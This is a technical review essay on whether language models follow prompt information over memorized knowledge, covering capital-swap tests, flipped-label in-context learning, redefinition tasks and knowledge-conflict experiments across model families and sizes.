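The example in Niu and colleagues' paper swaps the capitals of Canada and Germany. After "Canada's capital is Berlin and Germany's capital is", the right answer is Ottawa. A model could give that answer by following the swap.

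The model could also reach the right answer without using the word "switch". The phrase "capital is" makes a capital city likely to come next, and the two countries in the prompt make Ottawa and Berlin the most likely answers. The prompt has just given Berlin as Canada's capital, and two countries almost never share a capital in ordinary text, so a second "Berlin" becomes less likely, which leaves Ottawa. Every item in the test names two countries and one of their capitals, so this shortcut always gives the right answer, and even a perfect score couldn't show whether the model used it or understood the exchange.

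This possibility follows from the wording of the prompt, not from experiments on Pythia. There is also reason to doubt it, because language models readily repeat words from the prompt, which would make "Berlin" more likely the second time. The published scores don't show which tendency is stronger.

Suppose a model uses the shortcut and completes "Germany's capital is" with Berlin when it sees nothing else, but with Ottawa after the full prompt. This meets the definition of an override, because the output has changed from the stored answer to the one the prompt calls for. But the change may be due to the earlier mention of Berlin rather than the announced exchange. The score alone can't support the stronger claim that the model set a stored fact aside because the prompt's premise required it.

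Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. "Berlin" is both the memorized answer and the only city in the prompt, so the model may have recalled it or copied it. "Toronto" would suggest that the model followed the exchange but was mistaken about Canada's capital. The scoring considers only the most probable next token, so "now" would count as an error even though "Ottawa" might have come next.

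### Controls for the capital swap

Some small changes to the prompt would separate these explanations. They are proposals, and Niu and colleagues did not run them.

The simplest control is a recall check, which gives the model "Canada's capital is" and "Germany's capital is" separately and keeps only the items where the model completes both correctly. Suppose a model passes the check on 700 of 1,000 items and gets 560 swaps right, 530 of them among those 700. Its reported score is 56%, but it scores 76% (530/700) on the items where the prompt conflicts with facts it learned in training. Running the check at every checkpoint would also show whether the ability to swap develops late because the model learns the capitals late.

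A matched sentence without a conflict, "Germany's capital is Berlin and Canada's capital is", would add a useful comparison. As in the swap, the answer is Ottawa and Berlin comes just before it. If a model completes this sentence correctly but fails the swap, it can retrieve Ottawa but has trouble with the exchange or the conflict.

Rotating the capitals of three countries makes the shortcut unreliable. Suppose Canada takes Germany's capital, Germany takes Japan's and Japan takes Canada's. After "Canada's capital is Berlin and Germany's capital is", the right answer is Tokyo, but Ottawa is also unused, so a model that picks an unused capital at random will be right only half the time. Reversing the rotation on half of the items makes Ottawa the right answer on those items, which prevents a model from scoring above 50% by always preferring one city. The prompt must stop before it names a second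 capital. If it said that Germany's capital is Tokyo and then asked about Japan, only Ottawa would be left and the shortcut would work again.

Rotations are harder to follow than swaps, so a model might fail for reasons unrelated to stored facts. The same puzzle about objects would provide a baseline. For example, Anna has a red hat, Ben has a blue one and Carl has a green one. Anna takes Ben's hat, Ben takes Carl's and Carl takes Anna's. What color is Ben's hat now? A model that solves the hat version but fails with capitals has trouble retrieving the capitals or setting the real ones aside. The recall check can rule out the possibility that it doesn't know them.

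Another control compares "If we switch the capitals of Canada and Germany, then Germany's capital is" with the same prompt beginning "If we do not switch". The right answers are Ottawa and Berlin, respectively. Neither prompt names a city, so the model can't answer by copying a city from the prompt or by avoiding one. A model that always answers Ottawa, or always Berlin, gets half of the prompts right but never both in a pair, so a pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. Some models may handle "not" badly, and a second wording, such as "If we leave the capitals as they are", would help detect that.

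| Prompt | Right answer | Memorized answer | Unused capital of a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original swap, after "Canada's capital is Berlin" | Ottawa | Berlin | Ottawa |
| Three-country rotation, after "Canada's capital is Berlin" | Tokyo | Berlin | Tokyo or Ottawa |
| "If we switch …", no city named | Ottawa | Berlin | Ottawa or Berlin |
| "If we do not switch …", no city named | Berlin | Berlin | Ottawa or Berlin |

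The last two prompts also allow a finer measurement than right or wrong. Let *D* be the change in the log-odds of Ottawa against Berlin when the prompt calls for a switch:

D = log [P(Ottawa | switch) / P(Berlin | switch)] − log [P(Ottawa | no switch) / P(Berlin | no switch)]

Suppose a model gives Ottawa a probability of 0.30 and Berlin 0.40 when the prompt calls for a switch, and 0.05 and 0.80 when it doesn't. The ratio of Ottawa to Berlin rises twelvefold, from 0.0625 to 0.75, and D is about 2.5. The model fails the swap under the published scoring because Berlin is still the most probable token, even though the instruction made Ottawa much more probable relative to Berlin.

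### A dictionary with wrong translations

Token translation could become a test of override if the prompt gave false translations:

> cat -> Hund; dog -> Eule; owl -> Katze; dog ->

The prompt's answer is now "Eule", and the memorized answer is "Hund". Each German word appears once, so a tendency to repeat words from the prompt doesn't by itself favor either answer. The list should exclude words spelled the same in both languages.

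The dictionary has to contain the tested word, because arbitrary false pairs give no rule for translating a new one. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a random formula to assign words to ten labels and gave Llama-3-8B examples from which to infer the formula. The model's accuracy stayed close to 10%, which is what guessing would achieve. It did far better when they repeated the same ten pairs many times, so that it only had to look up the earlier answer.

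A false dictionary would therefore test whether a model uses the answer in the prompt over a stored translation. The test needs a baseline in which no stored answer competes with the prompt, such as "cat -> river; dog -> seven; owl -> paper; dog ->". If a model gave "seven" 95% of the time but "Eule" in the false dictionary only 70% of the time, the stored translation would be the most likely reason for the difference. Capable models should score high on the baseline. In Niu and colleagues' copying test, Pythia 12B gave the right token 91% to 99% of the time when a pattern of two random tokens repeated.

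Wang and colleagues also altered the answers in translation tasks, but they spelled them backwards instead of remapping the pairs. Their tasks included English to French, English to German, and countries to capitals. If the input is "dog" and the language is German, the right answer is "dnuH". Llama-3-8B was more likely to reverse the input, which would give "god". The researchers conclude that the model falls back on tasks closer to those in its training, since reversed words are less rare in text than reversed translations. The model picked up the reversal from the examples but missed the translation. This is little evidence about overriding, because neither "god" nor "dnuH" is the stored translation of "dog".

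Two other experiments scrambled dictionaries, but neither set a false translation in the prompt against a true one the model had learned in training. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) replaced phrasebook entries in the prompt to find out which layers of the network read them, and found that earlier layers read earlier phrasebooks. The phrasebooks were random from the start, so the new entries didn't contradict any real translation. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used a shuffled dictionary to recode Arabic and Russian training text word by word, which changed what the model learned in the first place. Shuffling the dictionary lowered a measure of how well knowledge carried over between the recoded text and English from 12.6% to 3% for Arabic and from 23.3% to 3.6% for Russian. Tests with flipped labels come closer to setting the prompt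 against training, since they label praise "negative" and complaints "positive".

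## Can examples or instructions give familiar words and labels new meanings?

Suppose a prompt lists film reviews with flipped labels, followed by a new rave review for the model to label. The model would answer "negative" if it followed the examples and "positive" if it relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The best-known early experiment on wrong labels suggested that they have little effect on models' performance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on labelling and multiple-choice tasks, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points on labelling tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice.

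Min and colleagues found that other changes lowered scores more. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when the example texts were replaced with unrelated sentences, and by 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words and the model had to predict the label directly. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the kind of text to expect, the available labels and the format of the answer. On this view, the model has already learned in training which label goes with which text, and demonstrations identify a familiar task, much as they do in token translation.

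### Why flipped labels are a stronger test

Random labels don't give the model a consistent new rule to follow. With two labels, a random one is right half of the time, so about eight of the 16 examples support the usual meaning and the other eight support its opposite. A model that still labels rave reviews "positive" may be ignoring the labels, or it may have detected that they are uninformative and relied on its training instead. With flipped labels, every example supports the same rule, and that rule always gives the opposite of the answer learned in training.

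Min and colleagues came close to this test when they made every label in the examples wrong, which flips the labels if there are only two. The score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fell by nearly 10% on labelling tasks but was still higher than with no examples. But some of those tasks had more than two labels, so the wrong labels didn't always form a consistent alternative.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, studied flipped labels directly. They used six tasks with two labels each, such as judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each label, and the researchers flipped a growing share of them, from none to all. They kept the ordinary labels as the right answers for the test items, so low accuracy means that the prompt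 has overridden the learned meaning. A model that ignores the flip keeps its normal score. A model that follows it perfectly turns every right answer into a wrong one and every wrong answer into a right one:

accuracy with flipped examples = 1 − accuracy with ordinary examples

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a post-trained OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with ordinary examples to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped, so it followed the flipped examples 77.5% of the time. Reversing every answer would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%. The lowest accuracy among Google's PaLM base models was 31%. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed above 50%, the score for guessing. GPT-3 models of every size fell to about 50% but no further. For them, the flipped examples weakened the labels' usual meanings without establishing the new ones.

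Small models might fail to flip because the labels' usual meanings are too strong, or because the models learn little from example labels of any kind. To test this, the researchers replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", which have no usual link to praise or complaint. This change reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. So small models fail to flip at least partly because they learn little from example labels, even when those labels have no competing meaning.

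Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override learned meanings emerges as models grow. The best evidence comes from PaLM, whose three versions had the same training data and method and differed only in size. The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret, because the company had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and GPT-3 did not flip its answers even with 175 billion parameters. Further training also matters, since versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions never fell below chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment on other base and chat models, with ten times as many test prompts per dataset, and also found that flipped labels affected larger models more.

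### Can enough examples cancel the training?

If 32 examples can reverse most of a model's answers, a few hundred might reverse all of them. The flipped rule is as simple as the ordinary one, so a system that learned only from the examples would eventually do equally well on both. An ideal Bayesian learner would too, if it initially gave the flipped rule some probability.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested whether models behave this way. They used Falcon, LLaMA and Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks, and measured performance at every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. This took little extra computation because a language model predicts every token in its prompt, including the label of each example. A single pass therefore shows how well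 the model predicts labels after zero, one, two or more examples.

They first repeated the random-label experiment and got a different result from Min and colleagues. Random labels made the correct label less probable in almost every case where the model could do the task at all, and Llama 2 70B did worse on all nine tasks. The effect often didn't show up in accuracy, because a model that lowers the probability of "positive" from 95% to 70% still answers "positive". The effect also grew with the number of examples, and Min and colleagues had mostly used no more than 16.

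When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels, they counted the flipped label as correct, so high accuracy means that a model learned the flip. The models reached accuracies well above chance, but their performance levelled off below what they achieved with ordinary labels, and the gap remained even when the prompt was full. The gap was clearest in the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the labels. With two labels and natural logarithms, a 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.20 and a 70/30 split 0.61. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised the final entropy by 0.39 for Falcon 40B and by 0.17 for Llama 2 70B.

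The flipped labels are probably harder to learn because "positive" and "negative" already have their usual meanings. When the researchers labeled the two kinds of review "A" and "B" instead, the models learned equally well whichever letter stood for praise. They learned these neutral labels more slowly than the ordinary ones but faster than the flipped ones, although the mapping is equally simple in all three cases.

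Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when there were few examples but made no difference once there were enough. In another experiment, the labels switched from ordinary to flipped, or the reverse, partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models leaned towards whichever rule they had seen last. How strongly a prompt counteracts training therefore depends on the order of its examples as well as their number.

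Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt cannot overcome what a model has learned about labels, and they reject the claim that large models can override it. The dispute is partly about what counts as an override. Jerry Wei and colleagues counted one when a model followed flipped labels more often than chance, and most of the models that Kossen and colleagues highlight would meet that standard. Kossen and colleagues required a model to handle flipped labels as well as ordinary ones. Text-davinci-002 also fails that test, scoring 77.5% with flipped labels and 90.3% with ordinary ones. The two papers do disagree about the role of model size. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters learned flipped labels that the larger GPT-3 did not, so parameter count can't fully explain the results.

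The levelling off is good evidence that examples don't simply cancel training over the range tested. But these models accepted a few thousand tokens at most, while many current ones accept far longer prompts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model came to follow flipped labels for financial news, though it needed many more examples than it did to take on a persona. That experiment measured the probability of the flipped label, but didn't establish whether the model ever became as confident as it would be with ordinary labels.

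### Why small models struggle

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that none ever overrode a label's meaning in any of the eight tasks. However, the paper counts an answer as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. These two labels always differ, so even a model that followed the flip perfectly would have an override rate of zero.

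The paper's accuracy figures are more informative. These are the results for short film reviews with eight examples in the prompt. The last column is 100 minus the accuracy with flipped examples, since there are only two labels.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Answers that followed the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
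| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 91.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, post-trained | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, post-trained | 84.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% |

With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the flip more often than not. Its accuracy fell from 83.4% with two examples to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, the most tested, and was still falling quickly. The flip had less effect on other tasks, and the model's average accuracy over the five two-label tasks was 45.5%, just below chance. The prompts also told the models to classify each review as positive or negative, which conflicts with the examples, so some of the resistance to the flip may come from following that instruction.

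Tasks with more labels produced a different kind of failure. For news articles on four topics, Krishna Kumar moved every label one place along, so that "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business" and so on. Given eight examples spread over the four topics, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the shifted label 20.8%, and neither about 35%. The examples disrupted the model's usual answers without teaching it the new scheme.

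Krishna Kumar proposes that the models resist because label words act as anchors. In this account, training gives "positive" a stable place in the model's internal representations, and examples can change how the model relates a review to that place but can't move it. The models' reluctance to flip fits this idea, but the study looked only at answers, not at representations. Its results also show that the anchors do not always hold. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, works better than examples alone. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to decide whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, and answer "no" if it did. They did badly with examples in the prompt and significantly better with fine-tuning.

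Attention heads let a transformer look back at each earlier example. A state-space model has none and instead compresses the text it has read into a running summary of fixed size, so testing one can help show whether learning a flip requires attention heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba2, with two hybrids, Zamba2 and Hymba, and three transformers, all with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers consistently replaced each right label with a wrong one, in both the examples and the scoring, and gave the models up to 32 examples.

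The flipped examples improved every model's score, and the transformers improved most. But Wang, Tse and Zhu measured improvement against each model's score with no examples, which is low when the flipped label counts as correct. On a two-label task, a model that normally gets 70% right would start at 30% against the flipped labels. If examples raise its score to 50%, it has gained 20 points but still follows the flip only half of the time. The experiment shows that models without attention heads respond to flipped labels, but such a gain doesn't establish that the prompt has overridden the model's training.

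### Redefined symbols and altered quotations

An instruction can state a new meaning outright. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, produced two tests of this kind. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the winning entries. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 items such as this:

> Redefine π as 462. Q: What is the first digit of π?

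The answer should be 4, but a model that relies on the usual value of π will answer 3. Other items change how an expression should be read. One tells the model to treat "998+109" as text and asks for its first digit, which is 9, while the first digit of the sum is 1. The other test, Memo Trap, has 936 items that ask for an altered version of a well-known phrase. A model might have to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" instead of the memorized "fonder". In both tests, the model chooses between two answers by picking the one to which it assigns the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

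On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families it scored at or below chance. Most families got steadily worse at Memo Trap as model size increased, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the usual meanings and phrases more firmly, so these are harder to override.

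This looks like the reverse of the flipped-label results, in which larger models were more likely to abandon the usual meaning. But a flipped-label prompt demonstrates the new rule 32 times, while a Redefine item states it once. Many of the contest's models were also base models. And the small models' better scores may have little to do with understanding the instruction. In the π item, the answer, 4, is already in the prompt as the first digit of 462, so a model that knows little about π could get it by copying.

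In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the contest's tasks. In a U-shaped trend, performance falls as models grow and then recovers in the largest ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine, instruction only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
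| Redefine, one worked example added | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Redefine, one example with written reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Memo Trap, instruction only | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, one worked example added | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Memo Trap, one example with written reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

Six of the contest's eleven tasks, including Memo Trap but not Redefine, became U-shaped in PaLM, with scores falling and then rising as model size increased. On Memo Trap, the largest model still scored below chance and below the smallest model. Adding one worked example had a much bigger effect, raising the largest model's score on Redefine by 25 points and removing the downward trend. So the largest PaLM model could use a new definition, but often didn't when given only the instruction.

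Written reasoning helped further with Memo Trap in all but the smallest model, which probably could not produce useful reasoning. These results come from text that the models wrote, while the others come from a choice between two answers, so they aren't strictly comparable. Jason Wei and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that medium-sized models can recite the quotation but not follow the instruction, whereas the largest can begin to do both.

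Models trained to reason before answering do not clearly show the old pattern. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave both tasks to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and varied how long the models reasoned. On Redefine, Claude improved with longer reasoning, while the OpenAI models performed roughly the same. On Memo Trap, the OpenAI models improved with longer reasoning. Claude did worse when it reasoned than when it answered immediately, but its performance did not fall further as it reasoned for longer.

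### What current models do

Wu and Xiao (2026) report the newest results on Redefine in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the 1,244 items, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, which makes their results the clearest case of override among the tests of labels and definitions. The items have been public for years, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which could inflate their scores somewhat.

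Wu and Xiao also wrote questions about an invented trading desk and an invented restaurant group. Some of the questions used common words with special meanings. With no definition in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra got more questions wrong about these words (36.5%) than about invented words (12.7%) or words used normally (4.2%). Across all three kinds of word, a short explanation from the source cut the error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%.

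Definitions helped less in real contracts. One distribution agreement uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks, and the model was asked whether this covers a similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when given the definition. But across 1,500 contract questions, definitions raised its accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Not all of the remaining errors show the model using a term's learned meaning instead of the contract's, because some definitions depend on other parts of the contract and some of the questions, which a model had drafted, were faulty.

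Later text can also undo a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, testing 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. In their example, the model is told that "letter" means "mouse" and must complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (such as "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word (such as "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

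The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the test. An ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more probable completion again, although it had almost no effect without the instruction. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the word in its new sense, left the redefinition intact. The reversal may still be consistent with the instruction, which explained how to interpret "letter" but didn't require the model to write "letter" whenever it referred to a mouse. A person following the same instruction might well write "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this ambiguity, and they tested only one model.

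There seem to be no flipped-label results for the current frontier models. GPT-6 Astra's 99.8% score shows that it follows a new meaning when the prompt states one outright. The score doesn't show what the model would do with 32 mislabelled film reviews and no explanation, when it could reasonably treat the labels as either a new rule or mistakes.

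## When the prompt states a false fact, does the model answer from the prompt or from memory?

Yu and colleagues built the Poland prompt to test this. They paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts, then ran them on the GPT-2 models and on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorized capital 43% of the time, the capital stated in the prompt 26% of the time, and neither 31% of the time.

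Much of the variation was correlated with how often the names appear in the training text. Pythia's training text, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. The models gave the memorized answer more often for common countries than for rare ones. They were also less likely to answer with the prompt's false capital when its name was common in the Pile, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir in Micronesia. Larger models gave more memorized answers overall. As model size grew, the increase appeared first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

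These results all came from one sentence pattern, one subject and fairly small base models. In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much wider range.

### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

The replication covers seven Pythia models, now up to 12 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, eleven Qwen3 models from Alibaba and nine Ministral-3 models from Mistral. Besides capitals, it uses five relations from the ParaConflict dataset, such as the one between a company and its founder. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) introduced ParaConflict in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*.

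| Relation | Prompts | Mean share of memorized answers | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 47,299 | 0.30 | +0.48 |
| Athlete and sport | 532 | 0.22 | +0.80 |
| Book and author | 500 | 0.18 | +0.81 |
| Company and headquarters | 500 | 0.07 | +0.77 |
| Company and founder | 203 | 0.07 | +0.81 |
| Country and official language | 193 | 0.58 | +0.43 |
| All six | | 0.24 | +0.53 |

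On average, the models gave the memorized answer to 24% of the prompts. The last column shows the Spearman rank correlation, which would be +1 if every larger model gave more memorized answers than every smaller one. According to the replication, Yu and colleagues never explicitly stated that larger models give more memorized answers, but they do say so in their introduction, and the positive correlations support their claim.

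The trend is less consistent within families. The next table gives the percentage of memorized capitals, averaged over the ten groups of countries with published figures in the replication.

| Family | Range of sizes | Memorized capitals, smallest model to largest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M to 1.5B | 5, 7, 13, 31 |
| Pythia | 160M to 12B | 3, 10, 15, 39, 64, 34, 44 |
| Qwen3, base | 0.6B to 14B | 14, 13, 21, 23, 28 |
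| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.6B to 32B | 3, 4, 12, 29, 1, 12 |
| Ministral-3, base | 3B to 14B | 30, 43, 67 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | 3B to 14B | 87, 88, 89 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | 3B to 14B | 8, 30, 60 |

In Pythia, the share of answers that give the memorized capital peaks at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size that Yu and colleagues tested. In the post-trained Qwen3 models, it rises to 29% at 8 billion parameters and then drops to 1% at 14 billion. At 14 billion, the share ranges from 1% to 89%, depending on the model family and its post-training.

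### Do larger models know more, or resist more?

A model can give a memorized answer only if it has memorized one. Let *K* be the share of facts that a model recalls when nothing contradicts them, and *R* the share of those facts that it still gives when the prompt contradicts them. If the model never produces a fact under conflict that it failed to recall without one, the share of memorized answers, *M*, is:

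M = K × R

Suppose a small model recalls 20% of the facts and still gives the memorized answer for half of those when the prompt contradicts them, so M is 10%. A larger model recalls 80% but gives the memorized answer for only 30% of those, so M is 24%. The larger model gives more memorized answers even though the prompt overrides a larger share of the facts it recalls.

Recall did rise steeply with size. When the prompt didn't contradict the facts, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of them across the six relations and the largest recalled 53%. The Qwen3 base models went from 28% to 64%, and the best Ministral-3 base model reached 78%. This rise must account for much of the strong correlation for books and authors, since many of the smaller models recalled none of the authors.

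Capitals are a better test of resistance because the 23 models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had learned most of them. Among these models, the correlation with size is only about +0.1, recalculated from the published figures, compared with +0.48 for all 31 models. Most of the pooled trend on capitals therefore comes from the eight smallest models. Size still mattered within some families, such as the Ministral-3 base models, but differences between families largely hid this effect.

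In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separated how many facts a model knows from how often it keeps to them when the prompt contradicts them. They gave four OpenAI models, with 0.3 to 175 billion parameters, passages in which a false answer replaced the true one. Over all questions, larger models had a higher memorization ratio, meaning that they more often gave the true answer from memory instead of the false one in the passage, because they knew more of the answers. When the researchers kept only the questions that each model could answer without the passage, the ratio generally fell with size, so larger models gave up a larger share of the facts they knew.

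That result has a weakness, because the models were compared on different facts. The smallest model could answer only 121 of the questions and the largest 2,773. The 121 are probably well-known facts, which are the hardest to override, while the 2,773 must include many obscure ones. The paper doesn't report a comparison on the facts that all four models knew, which would remove this difference.

### Familiar facts resist more, with exceptions

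Because some models' training text is secret, Fouilhé and colleagues tested the frequency effect with a software package that estimates how common a word is in web pages, Wikipedia and news. They divided the countries into ten groups from rarest to most common. They counted a model as supporting the effect if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and its share of memorized answers was at least 0.3 and that share was at least five percentage points higher in the most common group than in the rarest.

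Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. Pythia-12B gave the memorized capital for 10.9% of prompts about the rarest countries and 74.5% of those about the most common. Only three of the nine Ministral-3 models met both conditions, although five more showed a weaker effect in the same direction.

The effect was absent in the post-trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the correlations were +0.01 and +0.07. The 14-billion-parameter result is weak evidence, because that model gave the memorized capital only about 1% of the time, so the rate could barely vary between countries. Its base version is a better counterexample, because it gave memorized answers about 28% of the time and was no more likely to do so for common countries than for rare ones.

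Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the Qwen3 models may have learned even rarely mentioned capitals firmly, because they trained on a reported 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. The second is that the word counts may not reflect Qwen3's training text well. Counts of single words are imperfect, since "Turkey" is also a bird and "Jordan" a surname. But the same counts predicted the answers of the four smaller Qwen3 base models well, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.72, and those models reportedly trained on the same amount of text. Inaccurate counts are therefore less likely to be the main reason. The results also suggest that a large amount of training text removes the frequency effect only when the model is big enough.

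Other methods also provide evidence that prompts change a model's answers less when the subject is familiar. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* scored how far statements added to the prompt shifted a model's answers about real and invented names, across 122 kinds of question. In Pythia-6.9B, the shift was significantly smaller for real names in 73 of the 122 open questions. This difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Among real names, the score correlated only modestly (−0.23) with how often the name and its answer appeared close together in the training text.

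Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured familiarity without any training data. They asked each question in seven paraphrased forms and grouped the answers that agreed. Memory strength is then

S = Σᵢ (Nᵢ / 7) × log (Nᵢ / 7)

where Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. Seven identical answers give the maximum of 0, six that agree and one that differs give −0.41, and seven different answers give −1.95. In all six models tested, stronger memory went with more memorized answers when the prompt contained a false claim.

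In the same study, the tendency to answer from memory was only loosely related to model size. On common questions with a one-sentence false claim, GPT-4 chose the memorized answer 50% of the time and the older ChatGPT 19%. LLaMA2-70B chose it 3% of the time, less often than the smaller LLaMA2-7B, at 7%. Claude 3.5 chose it only 2% of the time but chose "Uncertain" 42% of the time, a response that would be missed by counting only answers from the prompt or from memory.

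A frequency effect can also be hard to see when a model nearly always follows the prompt. In early 2026, Jeripity Venkata asked five post-trained models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and put one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, and the subject's popularity on Wikipedia made almost no difference. In another version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user introduced the false sentence as a new source. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the least popular subjects but only 71.0% of the most popular. Claude's figures were nearly the same, while Gemini still switched about 95% of the time.

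These high rates can't be explained by the model not knowing the correct answers. In a third version, a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer for 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, almost the same rate as for the questions it had answered incorrectly.

### Post-training moved the results in both directions

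Fouilhé and colleagues also compared base models with post-trained versions of the same size. Post-training lowered the share of memorized answers, averaged over the six relations, by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and 5.0 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning. In Ministral-3 Instruct, it raised the average share by 20.9 points, and the share on capitals alone by 41.4 points.

These averages include effects in opposite directions. In Qwen3-8B, post-training raised memorized answers by 5.2 points on capitals but lowered them by 59.8 points on book authors. In the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size, it raised them by 61.6 points on book authors. Post-training therefore did not consistently favor the prompt or memory in this experiment.

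These figures are limited evidence about chatbots because of how the researchers presented the prompts. Every model received the same raw text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, and wrote at most ten tokens. This made the comparison with base models fair, but post-trained models are not normally used this way, and the reasoning models had no room to reason. This may partly explain why Ministral-3 Instruct kept giving the real capitals here while the chat models in Jeripity Venkata's test accepted nearly every false claim, though the two tests also used different facts and models.

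### Repeating, supporting and denying the claim

ParaConflict includes a longer version of each prompt, in which a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborates the false claim. With this version, all 31 models answered from the prompt more often, with a median gain of 19 percentage points. The gain was only one point in two GPT-2 models that already answered from the prompt more than 90% of the time, but 57 points in the base version of Qwen3-8B, which went from 39% to 97%.

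The supporting passage is both longer and more persuasive than the single sentence. To test length alone, the researchers put unrelated text about plant cells between the false claim and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, adding 128 tokens of this text raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%, about as much as a supporting passage might have. The effect did not hold consistently in other model families: the same text lowered the share by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model, though it raised it in a few others. Length therefore can't explain why a supporting passage worked in every model.

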